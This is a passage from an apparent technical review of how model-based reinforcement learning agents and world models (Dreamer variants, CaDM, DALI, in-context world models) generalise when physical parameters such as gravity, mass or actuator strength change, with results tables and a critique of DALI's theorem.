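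The results were different for pole length in CartPole, where randomisation raised the extrapolation score by 0.11 and cRSSM raised it by a further 0.21. But pole length also changes the image, so knowing the length may help the agent interpret what it sees as well as predict the motion. When the agents observed state features instead, CartPole was easy for all of them. The lowest score was 0.945, for the default agent with both quantities outside the training range. This version of the task therefore can't distinguish a method that handles new physics well from one that handles it badly.

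The last column of the table shows that with both quantities varied, cRSSM extrapolated worse than plain randomisation, at 0.677 against 0.764. This may be because cRSSM relies on the context and must interpret values it never received in training, such as a gravity of 19.6. The randomised agent responds only to how the body moves, which may differ less from what it saw in training.

After 100,000 steps, cRSSM scored higher than the randomised agent on this test, at 0.447 against 0.401, but it fell behind with longer training. The two sets of scores use different experts, so only the rankings are comparable. With images, the appended-context agent extrapolated better than cRSSM in all three Walker settings, although cRSSM did better when both quantities had varied in training and only one was outside its training range.

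Prasanna and colleagues conclude that supplying the context helps, and that cRSSM is the best way to do so overall. Their pooled results support this, but the results in individual settings support only a weaker claim, that the context often helps and no single way of supplying it is always best. Röder and colleagues later compared cRSSM with an agent that has to infer the context.

### Images of poles the agent never trained on

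Prasanna and colleagues also examined the world models' images. They varied pole length because, unlike gravity, it is visible in images. In one test, they gave the encoder an image of a pole of length 0.1 or 1.0, both outside the training range, and gave the model the correct length. The appended-context agent redrew these as the shortest or longest pole from its training range. cRSSM came closer, drawing a short pole that was blurry but shorter than any in training, and a long one that added pixels to the top of the longest pole from training.

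A second test gave the model a counterfactual context, meaning a pole length that did not match the image. The redrawn pole should match the stated length if the model takes the length from the context, but stay unchanged if the latent state already contains the length from the image. The poles cRSSM redrew matched the stated length more closely than the appended-context agent's did. Prasanna and colleagues take this as a sign that cRSSM stores the context separately from the rest of the scene, which they think explains its better generalisation.

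The images don't fully support that explanation. cRSSM's decoder receives the context directly, so it could learn to draw a longer pole even if the model's predictions of motion did not change. Each image reconstructs a single moment, so it can't show whether the model predicts that a longer pole will fall more slowly. Despite its better images, cRSSM also did not control the pole well at lengths outside the training range, scoring only 0.374. Comparing predicted and actual motion over several steps would test the explanation more directly, and would also work for gravity and actuator strength.

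### New levels instead of new physics

An earlier study of a model-based agent had more encouraging results, but it did not change the physics. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on unseen levels. They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had the same code base, network architecture and replay strategy but no world model or planning.

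MuZero did better on the unseen levels. After 30 million frames of training, it also exceeded the best published results, which came from agents trained on 200 million. Its performance improved again when it was trained to predict future observations or its own future latent states in addition to the usual rewards, values and actions. With this extra objective, it also needed fewer training levels to do well.

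New Procgen levels have new maps, terrain and backgrounds, but the rules of the game stay the same. Walls still block the player and coins still earn rewards.

Anand and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. MuZero did well when the task was familiar and only the goal had moved, and it outperformed the Q-learning agent when learning 45 tasks at once. Planning and the extra prediction objectives helped less on entirely new tasks, which had new reward functions but again the same dynamics. An agent can thus generalise well to one kind of change and poorly to another, so we can infer little from its Procgen scores about how it would perform under stronger gravity.

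### Measurements of other world models

TD-MPC2 plans at decision time, so testing it under changed physics shows how well a planner performs when its model is out of date. Goh, Yang and Luan (*Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, 2026) tested it on 102 tasks with five disturbances applied at once: observation noise, action noise, a sudden change of velocity, random forces and a change in gravity. They also tested its policy network with the planner switched off.

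| Benchmark | Full agent: undisturbed / disturbed | Policy alone: undisturbed / disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite (return) | 820 / 616 | 560 / 390 |
| Meta-World (success) | 84% / 51% | 82% / 49% |
| MyoSuite, muscle-driven bodies (success) | 40% / 40% | 18% / 17% |
| ManiSkill2, robot manipulation (success) | 65% / 66% | 48% / 63% |

On the Control Suite, the full agent lost 25% of its return and the policy alone lost 30%. A separate network that Goh and colleagues trained to imitate the planner lost 35%. The agent therefore lost no more when it planned with an inaccurate model than when it acted without planning, and planning may have made it slightly more robust.

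The margins of error are wide, about 100 points either way for the disturbed returns. On ManiSkill2 they are so wide that the apparent stability means little. Only one of the five disturbances, the change in gravity, was a lasting change in the physics. Goh and colleagues report only the combined effect of all five, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss came from gravity.

*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He et al., 2026) changes only physical properties. It tests joint-embedding models, which predict a compact representation of the next image rather than its pixels. One of them, DINO-WM, gets its representations from a pretrained image encoder. A planner uses the model to search for actions that lead to a state matching a picture of the goal.

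Luo and colleagues trained the models on 135 physical configurations of each environment and tested them on 75 planning tasks across 15 unseen configurations. They compared the standard DINO-WM, which receives only a short window of recent images and actions, with a version that has a longer window and one that receives the true physical values in both training and testing.

| Task and hidden property | Standard | Longer window | True values supplied |
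|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block (centre of mass) | 53.3% | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| Reach with a two-jointed arm (joint damping) | 52.0% | 56.0% | 86.7% |
| Bounce a ball into a cup (energy lost on impact) | 44.0% | 50.7% | 86.7% |
| Slide a puck to a target (mass, friction and air drag) | 26.7% | 24.0% | 66.7% |

The difference for block-pushing is only five tasks out of 75, but the other three differences are large. The standard model had also trained across many configurations, so these differences show how much performance is lost by not knowing the physics. Luo and colleagues do not give success rates for the training configurations, so we can't tell how much performance falls between familiar and unfamiliar physics. A longer memory made little difference, perhaps because a few more frames don't reveal a table's friction unless something slides across it.

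Giving the model the true values of the physical parameters did not solve extrapolation either. When Luo and colleagues moved the damping of the arm's first joint outside the training range, the predictions of the model that received these values became much worse. This fits the suggestion that an agent that relies on a parameter's value can go wrong when that value is unfamiliar, although the test measured how well the model predicted images rather than success at the task.

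Other recent tests of the same family of models concern appearance and shape. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) provides a platform for varying mass, friction and gravity, but its published experiments on the block-pushing task vary properties such as colour, size and shape. A new background colour cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6%, and changing the block's size cut it to 20%. Because a block's size also affects how it responds to a push, the second drop may partly reflect changed physics, but the experiment does not separate this from the change in appearance.

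Further training does not always restore performance. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes DreamerV3 agents that learned to walk and then faced doubled gravity or motors at half strength. Agents that kept all their old experience as they continued training never recovered, while agents that discarded it recovered quickly. The same problem occurred with outdated rewards in the LoCA experiments. These results, from three training runs, concern continual learning and don't include a zero-shot score. *DreamSAC* (2026) also reports results for DreamerV3 with altered physical properties, but only after fine-tuning, so they don't show the initial loss either.

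### Comparison with model-free agents

Current evidence does not show whether model-based agents are more or less brittle than model-free agents when the physics changes. Prasanna and colleagues did not test any model-free agents, and Anand and colleagues kept the physics fixed in their matched comparison.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares TD-MPC2 with two widely used model-free algorithms on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The model-free algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses old experience. Each algorithm was trained once with standard physics and once at each of four levels of domain randomisation. Body masses stayed within 15%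 of normal at the narrowest level and ranged from half to 1.8 times normal at the widest. Joint damping, friction, actuator strength and limb lengths also varied.

Hamed and colleagues then tested every policy, without adaptation, in 15 contexts close to the standard physics and 15 further away. In the second group, masses were 15% to 30% above or below normal, and the other properties had also shifted. None of the three algorithms was consistently better than the others. Randomisation could help all three, but the effect depended on the task and the range.

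Agents trained on a range that covered the test contexts did not always do better than agents trained on a narrower one. On a task where a simulated finger spins an object, all three algorithms did well after training on the narrowest range, even though the more distant test contexts lay outside it. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range gives the agent more variety but makes the task harder to learn and gives the agent less experience of any one part of the range.

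Their transfer results come from the best training run of each algorithm, so they don't show how often an ordinary run fails. PPO collected experience from 2,048 simulations in parallel while the other two used their standard single-simulation set-up, so having a world model was not the only difference between the algorithms. The shifts were also milder than the largest ones Prasanna and colleagues tested, so a consistent difference could still appear under doubled gravity or very weak motors.

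Comparing scores across separate studies is less reliable still. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) tests SAC on three simulated bodies, with gravity or mass raised by half, or friction or damping doubled. On average, the policies kept between 69% and 82% of their original return, depending on how they had explored during training. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.903 that Dreamer's default walker scored when gravity was between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. The SAC figures divide an agent's return by its own return under the old physics, so unlike Dreamer's expert-normalised score, they count it as a loss when a change makes the task harder for every agent.

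The SAC figures also show a 13-point spread within a single model-free algorithm when only the exploration method changes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three model-free algorithms as they continue to learn after a change. Of the five kinds of change tested, a shift in dynamics harmed PPO the most but was the one a deep Q-network recovered from best. A result against one model-free agent is therefore weak evidence about model-free agents in general.

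To isolate the effect of the world model, an experiment could take two agents that differ only in whether they have one, as Anand and colleagues did, and test both under the changes in gravity and motor strength that Prasanna and colleagues used.

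## Methods that infer the changed dynamics from recent experience

An agent can estimate a cart's mass m by pushing it and measuring how much its speed changes. Suppose the motor pushes with a force u of 1 newton, the agent observes the speed at intervals dt of 0.05 seconds, and each observed change in speed has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. The true change is (u/m) dt, so dividing the observed change by u dt gives an estimate of 1/m. The standard error of this estimate is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 after one step, and averaging over 25 steps (1.25 seconds) reduces it to 0.04.

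The value of 1/m is 1 for a 1 kg cart and 0.833 for a 1.2 kg cart. The difference of 0.167 is smaller than the standard error after one push, but about four times the standard error after 25 pushes. An agent that relied entirely on its first estimate would typically make larger errors than one that kept its old model.

A better estimator also uses the average and spread of 1/m among the training carts. Suppose the standard deviation of 1/m is 0.167, and both 1/m and the measurement errors are normally distributed. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the new data and the training average, with the new data given a weight of 41% after one step and 95% after 25. A network trained to predict the motion of many carts should learn to do something similar. This keeps it from overreacting to measurement errors early in an episode, but also biases its estimate for an unusually heavy cart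 towards the masses it trained on.

### Actions that reveal the context

How fast the agent learns the mass depends on what it does. If the pushes are u₁ to uₙ and the errors have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the best estimate from the data alone is

σ / (dt √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²))

The precision of the mass estimate depends on the sum of the squared forces, so coasting adds no information. One step at 5 newtons is as informative as 25 steps at 1 newton or 2,500 steps at 0.1 newtons. On a frictionless track, a cart needs no force to stay at its target speed, so an agent that holds that speed perfectly learns nothing about the mass.

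This is harmless until the agent has to brake for a wall, as in the earlier example where the 1.2 kg cart needed 0.6 m to stop from 1 m/s. The agent could measure the mass by alternating short forward and backward pushes, which would hardly change the cart's average speed. But the cart covers about 1.25 m during 25 such pushes, so the agent would have to start them at least 1.85 m from the wall.

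Exploratory actions also help the agent separate two unknown quantities. If both drag and mass vary, holding a steady speed reveals only the drag, because the push needed equals the drag whatever the cart's mass. To infer the mass, the agent has to speed up or slow down.

The methods below replace the formula with learned networks. They mostly use whatever data the task produces rather than choosing actions to gather informative data. *DreamSAC* trains its agent to seek physically informative data, but the agent then adapts to new physical parameters by fine-tuning.

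### CaDM

CaDM, introduced in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo et al., 2020), uses two networks. A context encoder compresses the last 5 or 10 state changes and the actions into ten numbers, ĉ. A dynamics model then predicts the next state from the current state, the action and ĉ. The two networks are trained together, so the encoder learns to produce numbers that make the predictions accurate, without being given the true values of physical parameters such as mass.

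The loss has two additions meant to make ĉ describe the environment as a whole. The same ĉ has to help predict several later transitions, not only the next one. It also has to help a second model, b, predict backwards from each state to the one before it:

L = −(1/M) Σ [log f(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, ĉ) + β log b(s_i | s_{i+1}, a_i, ĉ)]

The sum runs over M later transitions, f is the forward model, and β weights the backward predictions. For the cart, forward and backward prediction both require 1/m, since the earlier speed is the later speed minus (u/m) dt. Lee and colleagues hoped that backward prediction would keep the encoder from fitting too narrowly to the forward dynamics in its training data. In their half-cheetah tests, the full loss worked best.

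The experiments combined CaDM with PETS, an ensemble of probabilistic dynamics models, and used model predictive control with a known reward function to choose actions. During training, the half-cheetah's mass and joint damping ranged from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal. In the moderate tests they were 0.4 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 1.6 times normal, and in the extreme tests 0.2 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 1.8 times normal. The table gives average returns over five runs.

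| Agent | Training | Moderate change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| PETS with CaDM | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| Single model | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 |
| Single model that also reads past transitions | 1,301 | 761 | 662 |
| GrBAL | 117 | −44 | −95 |

With CaDM, the agent kept 86% of its training return under moderate changes, compared with 46% for PETS alone. Its training return also nearly doubled, so the encoder helped with familiar variation too. The single model that took past transitions as direct input had similar information to CaDM but did worse than a single model without them, which suggests that the separate encoder and its losses matter. GrBAL, the gradient-based learner that did well in Nagabandi and colleagues' own experiments, failed here even in training. Lee and colleagues used a public implementation, so the set-up may partly explain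 GrBAL's poor results.

Gains were much smaller elsewhere. On a simplified humanoid under extreme changes, PETS scored 810 without CaDM and 815 with it.

Lee and colleagues also gave ĉ to a model-free PPO agent and compared it with a method that first collects data with a separate exploratory policy. The exploratory method did better on a pendulum with extreme changes, scoring −257 against −426 for PPO with CaDM and −1,357 for plain PPO, but PPO with CaDM did better on all four simulated robots.

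### Specialised predictors

A single dynamics model may blur together environments that behave very differently, such as a four-legged robot with one leg or another disabled. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model several output layers, or heads, on top of a shared network. For each stretch of experience, training updates only the head that predicted it best:

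L = min over h of [−(1/M) Σ log f_h(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, ĉ)]

Heads that are initially slightly better at predicting light bodies are therefore trained on more data from them and specialise in them. At test time, the planner uses the head with the lowest prediction error over the last ten or so transitions. Each head also receives the context vector ĉ from a CaDM-style encoder.

The heads specialised without environment labels. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, almost all the data from the two heaviest settings went to one head, and the data from each of the two lightest settings went mostly to its own separate head. When Seo and colleagues chose the head from one transition at a time on a hopping robot, the data from every mass was spread across the heads in nearly the same proportions. The cart example suggests that this happened because a single noisy transition contains little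 information about mass.

On a half-cheetah with masses outside the training range, the method reached an average return of 19,280, against 2,224 for PETS. Removing the encoder caused a steep drop, although the agent still beat PETS. Averaging the heads instead of selecting one also lowered performance. CaDM did not consistently beat PETS in these tests, which Seo and colleagues attributed to the small number of training environments (only four masses for the half-cheetah).

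The chosen head may not match the test dynamics exactly. If one head has learned 1 kg carts and another 2 kg carts, a 1.2 kg cart gets the 1 kg head, and only ĉ can correct the remaining error. Three heads worked best for the half-cheetah, because using more split similar environments between heads.

In *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Gong and Tao (2022) returned to a single predictor and tried to remove information from ĉ that doesn't describe the dynamics. An encoder that reads recent motion can easily record the body's speed as well as its mass. They found that CaDM's context vectors for a pendulum did not form clear clusters by environment.

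To fix this, Guo and colleagues train an extra network to recognise pairs of vectors from the same trajectory, which must share a context. But different trajectories can also come from the same environment, and treating them as different contexts would push their vectors apart. They therefore compare vectors by their effect on the predictions. They feed the same batch of states and actions to the predictor twice, once with each vector, and measure the average difference d between the predictions. The similarity of the two vectors is exp(−d/β), where β sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. For the cart, vectors that stand for 1 kg and 2 kg give different predictions for the same push, whereas vectors that differ only in leftover detail about past speeds give the same predictions.

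This raised returns on six tasks by 5.8% to 20.5% over multiple choice learning, the best earlier method on every task. On the half-cheetah, it scored 10,859, against 9,040 for multiple choice learning and 5,877 for CaDM. The 9,040 is less than half the score Seo and colleagues reported for multiple choice learning, their own method, because Guo and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' test settings. Scores from these papers are comparable only within a single table. In one pendulum test, a version without the comparison of effects had lower prediction errors during training but earned less reward, possibly because it had overfitted.

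*Prototypical context-aware dynamics generalization for high-dimensional model-based reinforcement learning* (2022) applied clustering to a latent world model like Dreamer's. It matches latent states to a set of learned prototypes and gives the result to the policy. *LeMémoire* (2026) continues this line of work with a memory-conditioned world model for planning in changing environments.

### Augmented World Models

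All of these encoders need training data from several environments. Ball and colleagues had recordings from only one, so they created the variety themselves. They started from MOPO, which trains a policy in a learned model and lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. For each transition the policy trains on, they multiply the change of state by random factors z, one for each dimension of the state:

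s′ = s + z ⊙ δ, where δ is the original change of state

The policy receives z as an input. Multiplying the cart's change in speed by 0.833 has the same effect as raising its mass from 1 to 1.2 kg, even though the data contains no heavier cart. Scaling the whole next state helped less, and scaling both the current and next states made generalisation worse.

At test time, z is unknown, so the agent starts by assuming that every factor is 1. It then fits a linear model of state changes to the data from the episode so far, and divides that model's prediction by the world model's to estimate z. Ball and colleagues chose a linear model because it learns quickly, and it became accurate in fewer than 100 steps. The weights of the policy and the world model stay fixed.

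Comparing two versions of the agent helps show whether the benefit comes from practice under varied dynamics or from knowing the context. Both trained with z as an input. In testing, one always received factors of 1, as if the dynamics had not changed, and the other inferred the factors.

| Change | MOPO | Augmented, factors fixed at 1 | Augmented, factors inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: mass and damping | 1,634 | 1,715 | 1,804 |
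| Ant: one leg disabled | 1,370 | 1,572 | 1,680 |
| Ant: two legs disabled | 700 | 697 | 795 |
| Half-cheetah: larger body parts | 4,891 | 5,194 | 4,968 |
| Half-cheetah: smaller body parts | 5,151 | 5,488 | 5,263 |

On the ant, inferring the context added about 100 points in each test, and with two legs disabled it accounted for the whole gain. On the half-cheetah with altered body parts, practice raised the score, but adding inference removed most of that gain. In another half-cheetah test, with changed mass and damping, the full method scored about 500 points more than MOPO, and only about 80 of those came from inferring the context. Practice therefore explains much of the improvement, and a poor estimate of the context can lower the score below what the agent would get without one.

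This is probably because scaling cannot imitate every change. Suppose the cart climbs a slope that takes 0.5 m/s² off its acceleration. When the mass rises to 1.2 kg, the correct factor is 0.67 for a 1-newton push but 0.78 for a 2-newton push, because the added mass reduces the acceleration from the push but not the deceleration from the slope. Ball and colleagues suggest that the altered bodies may lie outside the range of their augmentations, or be too nonlinear for a linear model.

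The results also depended on the dataset. The gain over MOPO was statistically significant in five of eight combinations of dataset and robot, with 49 settings of mass and damping for the half-cheetah and 25 for a two-legged walker. With medium-quality half-cheetah data, the gain was only 13 points out of about 3,000.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) also creates data for unseen contexts, but it uses the rate at which the dynamics and rewards change with the context. For a cart trained at 1 kg, this linear approximation gives the effect of a push on a 1.2 kg cart as 0.8, close to the true 0.833. At 2 kg it gives zero instead of 0.5, so such data are useful only near the training context.

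### DALI

Röder and colleagues built a context encoder into the third version of Dreamer and called the result dynamics-aligned latent imagination, or DALI. The encoder is a small transformer. It reads the last K observations and the actions between them, and outputs eight numbers:

ĉₜ = g(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ; aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

A separate network f uses them to predict the next observation, and the forward-dynamics loss is the average squared error:

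L_FD = E ‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, ĉₜ)‖²

As in CaDM, prediction forces the encoder to pick up the context.

An optional cross-modal loss ties ĉₜ to Dreamer's stochastic state zₜ, which represents what the current observation adds to the agent's memory:

L_cross = E ‖zₜ − Aĉₜ‖² + E ‖ĉₜ − Bzₜ‖²

A and B are learned matrices, so each representation must be roughly recoverable from the other. Röder and colleagues intended this to stop ĉₜ from collapsing to a constant and to keep it consistent with the world model. They used zₜ rather than the recurrent state hₜ because hₜ also holds details of the particular trajectory. But zₜ changes at every step while the context stays fixed, so the loss may also make ĉₜ encode temporary details, which Guo and colleagues tried to remove.

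There are two ways to pass ĉₜ to the rest of the agent, matching the two ways Prasanna and colleagues supplied the true context. Shallow integration, like their appended-context agent, adds ĉₜ only to the input of Dreamer's encoder, so during imagination the context is available only through the latent state from which the rollout began. Deep integration, like cRSSM, gives ĉₜ directly to most parts of the agent and holds it fixed throughout the imagined rollout.

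In both versions, the losses above train the context encoder, while Dreamer's own losses train the world model. The encoder adds only about 4% to the number of parameters.

### Large percentages and low scores

Röder and colleagues tested DALI on Walker and on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent moves a cup to catch a ball hanging from it on a string. They varied gravity in both tasks, actuator strength in Walker, and string length in Ball-in-Cup. The gravity ranges were the same as in Prasanna and colleagues' tests. The string measured 0.15 to 0.45 in training, and was as short as 0.03 and as long as 0.6 in the extrapolation tests. Each result combines ten training runs.

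A smaller experiment used Quadruped, a four-legged walker with twelve actuators. The table gives interquartile mean scores outside the training range. In the first three rows, the randomised agent's scores were calculated from the reported percentage gains.

| Task | Randomised Dreamer | Appended context | cRSSM | Best DALI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, features | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 (shallow, cross-modal loss) |
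| Ball-in-Cup, images | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 (shallow, cross-modal loss) |
| Walker, features | 0.751 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 (shallow) |
| Quadruped, features | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.389 (deep, cross-modal loss) |

Outside the training range on Ball-in-Cup, DALI scored 87.9% higher than randomised Dreamer with features and 96.4% higher with images. These are the paper's most striking figures, but randomised Dreamer's scores were very low, so the absolute gains were 0.17 and 0.13. All the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the training range, and DALI lost about 61% of its own score outside it with features and 71% with images. The gains are worthwhile, but the agent still fails in much of the test range.

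The results also vary a lot between runs. On Ball-in-Cup, Röder and colleagues report a probability above 0.6, which they describe as moderate, that a randomly chosen DALI run scores higher than a randomly chosen run of randomised Dreamer. At 0.6, randomised Dreamer would still score higher in about four comparisons out of ten.

On Walker with features, the gain over randomised Dreamer was 4.0%, or 0.03. The encoder may still have inferred the context well, since the task may leave little room for better prediction, and Benad and colleagues found that simple randomisation was enough on a similar walker. With images, the appended-context agent scored highest at 0.777, compared with 0.758 for DALI.

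A different version of DALI scored best on each of the three tasks. The cross-modal loss helped throughout Ball-in-Cup and mostly hurt on Walker, and deep integration was best only on Quadruped. Röder and colleagues suggest that the extra loss suits Ball-in-Cup's nonlinear swinging, while the effect of actuator strength is simple enough to learn without it. That may be right, but someone who has to choose a version before deployment can't count on getting the best score in each row. On Quadruped, for example, the plain shallow version scored 0.326, barely above the appended-context agent's 0.317.

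It is also unclear how much of DALI's advantage comes from inferring physics. Unlike Dreamer's recurrent network, DALI's transformer has direct access to each of the last K steps, so DALI has a better short-term memory as well as an extra training signal. Adding the same transformer to Dreamer without the forward-dynamics loss would separate the effect of the memory from that of the training signal.

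### When an inferred context beats the true one

In every row of the table, DALI also outperformed the agents that received the true context. An ideal learner would never do worse with the true context than without it, because it could ignore the extra information. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true values overfit to those seen in training.

For example, suppose a network trained on carts of 1 and 2 kg learns the effect of a push as a linear function of mass, 1.5 − 0.5m, which is correct for both carts. Given the true mass of a 3 kg cart, the network predicts that pushing has no effect, when the actual effect is 0.33. If an encoder supplied a mass of 2.33 kg instead, the prediction would be right. Because the encoder is meant to make predictions accurate, a false mass that compensates for the network's error is more useful than the true one.

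Different physical values can also have the same effect. The angle of a swinging ball accelerates in proportion to gravity divided by string length. With gravity at 19.6 and a string of 0.6, both values lie outside the training range, but the ball swings at the same rate as with the default values of 9.8 and 0.3. An agent that receives these values as inputs has seen neither in training, but it would see a familiar swing rate if it observed the ball's motion instead, though the ball would travel a larger distance.

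DALI's encoder appears to have learned a mixture of this kind. Röder and colleagues shifted each of the eight numbers in turn by one standard deviation and used the world model to generate imagined rollouts. They trained classifiers to tell the altered rollouts from the originals, and picked the number whose changes were easiest to detect. On Ball-in-Cup, shifting that number made the imagined ball swing faster and on a shorter string, as if gravity and string length had changed together. On Walker, the equivalent shift let the imagined body get up after a fall and keep walking, as if its motors were stronger.

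This is better evidence than a redrawn image of a single moment, because the imagined motion changed. But the classifier only detects that something changed, and it could detect a physically absurd change just as easily. The evidence for physical consistency therefore comes from the examples that Röder and colleagues inspected. A stronger test would check whether ĉ tracks gravity across unseen contexts and whether the altered rollouts match a simulator with altered gravity.

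*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops the idea further for model-free agents. It argues that existing methods fall short largely because they learn the context separately from the policy, so it learns the two together so that the context can capture what matters for behaviour. DALI, by contrast, trains its encoder separately from the policy.

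Inference may still do worse than supplying the true context. The encoder is also a trained network, and the response of a 3 kg cart is as unfamiliar to it as the number 3 is to an agent told the mass. The appended-context agent's lead on Walker with images shows that true values can still help outside the training range, as they did in most of Luo and colleagues' planning tasks. Supplying the true context is a useful comparison, but inference can score higher.

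### DALI's theorem

Röder and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a separate encoder should help. Its main assumptions are:

- Small changes in the context cause only small changes in the dynamics.
- The process mixes: the dependence between events K steps apart shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λK), where λ is the mixing rate.
- The policy explores enough that K steps of data from any two contexts differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least αK, for some positive α.

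The theorem then states that the encoder can capture nearly all the information about the context c:

I(c; ĉₜ) ≥ (1 − δ) h(c)

I is mutual information, h(c) is the differential entropy of the context, and δ is the share the encoder may miss. The required window grows in proportion to ln(1/δ)/λ, and the number of training windows in proportion to 1/δ². With δ at 0.01 and λ at 0.1, Röder and colleagues arrive at a window of about 64 steps, compared with an episode of 1,000. A second inequality compares the recurrent states of DALI and Dreamer:

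I(c; hₜ of DALI) ≥ I(c; hₜ of Dreamer) − ε(K)

where ε(K) shrinks in proportion to e^(−λK/2).

The cart example illustrates the exploration assumption. Under a steady 1-newton push, the 1 kg and 1.2 kg carts differ by about 0.35 nats per step, but coasting does not distinguish them. An agent that has learned to hold its target speed therefore violates the assumption just when it performs best. Röder and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may also fail when rewards are sparse or the environment is high-dimensional. The mixing assumption makes sense only within a given context, because if the mass varies between episodes, a sluggish response in the first second makes one in the last second more likely, however long the episode is.

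The first inequality is also weaker than it looks, because differential entropy depends on the units. For gravity spread evenly between 4.9 and 14.7 m/s², h(c) is ln 9.8, or 2.28 nats. An encoder that captures 99% of this leaves as much uncertainty about gravity as a uniform distribution about 1 m/s² wide. For string length between 0.15 and 0.45, h(c) is ln 0.3, which is negative. Mutual information is never negative, so an encoder that learned nothing would satisfy the inequality.

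The second inequality limits how much less information about the context DALI's recurrent state can hold than Dreamer's, but it does not show that DALI's holds more. The stronger claim, that DALI loses less information, depends on a lemma whose proof contains an error. The proof correctly starts from the fact that hₜ can hold no more information about the context than ĉₜ, from which it is computed. This implies that hₜ leaves at least as much uncertainty about the context as ĉₜ does, but the proof reverses this inequality. Another lemma assumes that the context can be recovered from the encoder's output, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

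The claimed data saving, a factor of T/K for episodes of length T, comes from comparing DALI with a hypothetical estimator that uses whole episodes. If 64 steps are enough to identify the context, Dreamer's recurrent network has received those steps too. It might still use them less effectively, but experiments would need to test this.

The theorem also has little bearing on the main results. It assumes deep integration, whereas the main experiments use shallow integration. It assumes that test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts, so it covers interpolation, where all the agents scored about the same, but not extrapolation, where DALI did better.

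Röder and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not address how well the policy performs. The theorem does not account for the time it takes to fill the window. With 0.05 seconds between steps, 64 steps take 3.2 seconds, and a cart moving at 1 m/s would hit a wall 2 m away before the encoder had a full window. The theorem also does not distinguish useful information from the rest. An encoder that recorded only whether the cart weighs more than 1.1 kg would capture very little of the information about its mass, but that could be enough to decide when to brake.

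## World models pretrained on many environments and adapted by context

A context encoder such as DALI's reduces the last few steps to a short list of numbers. An in-context world model instead takes a set of transition records as input. For the cart, one record could be a speed of 0.300 m/s, a push of 1 newton and a new speed of 0.342 m/s. If the measurement is exact, that record is enough to predict that the same cart, moving at 0.500 m/s, will reach 0.583 m/s after a push of 2 newtons. With a heavier cart, the records change but the model's weights stay the same. Large language models similarly learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

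### From records to a prediction

Yan and colleagues built a model that works from small images. The observation and action whose outcome it has to predict are together called the query. A prediction takes five steps:

1. An encoder E turns each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers.
2. A network T combines the two images and the action in each record into one vector, or token, mᵢ.
3. A network Q combines the query's observation and action into a vector q.
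4. An attention layer compares q with every token, gives each token a weight, and adds up their contents in those proportions.
5. A network P uses q and the weighted sum to predict the embedding of the next image, ẑ′.

With K records, the calculation is

mᵢ = T(oᵢ, aᵢ, o′ᵢ)

q = Q(E(o), a)

ẑ′ = P(q, attention(q, {m₁, …, m_K}))

If there are no records, a learned placeholder token takes their place.

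Each pretraining example draws an environment, records of random actions in it, and separate queries from the same environment. The loss is the squared difference between ẑ′ and the embedding of the image that followed, plus a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. The same query has different answers in different environments, so the model has to use the records to reduce its loss. After pretraining, the weights are frozen. Yan and colleagues call this amortised adaptation, because the model learns how to adapt during pretraining and then needs only new records for a new environment.

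### New pairs of familiar rules

For the main test in MechanismGrid, the models trained on nine single rules, such as rotating the agent's commands by 90 degrees or adding a wind that carries it south. The test used ten pairs of rules that had never occurred together in training, such as rotated commands with a southward wind. In this test, as mentioned earlier, 256 records raised accuracy from 31.6% to 69.3%.

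In separate runs on the same ten pairs, Yan and colleagues altered the records to find out what the models were using. The agents had 28 actions to reach a goal.

| Records supplied | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rule, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Each action moved to the next record | 40.2% | 7.4% |
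| Each outcome moved to the next record | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| Right rules, records in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |

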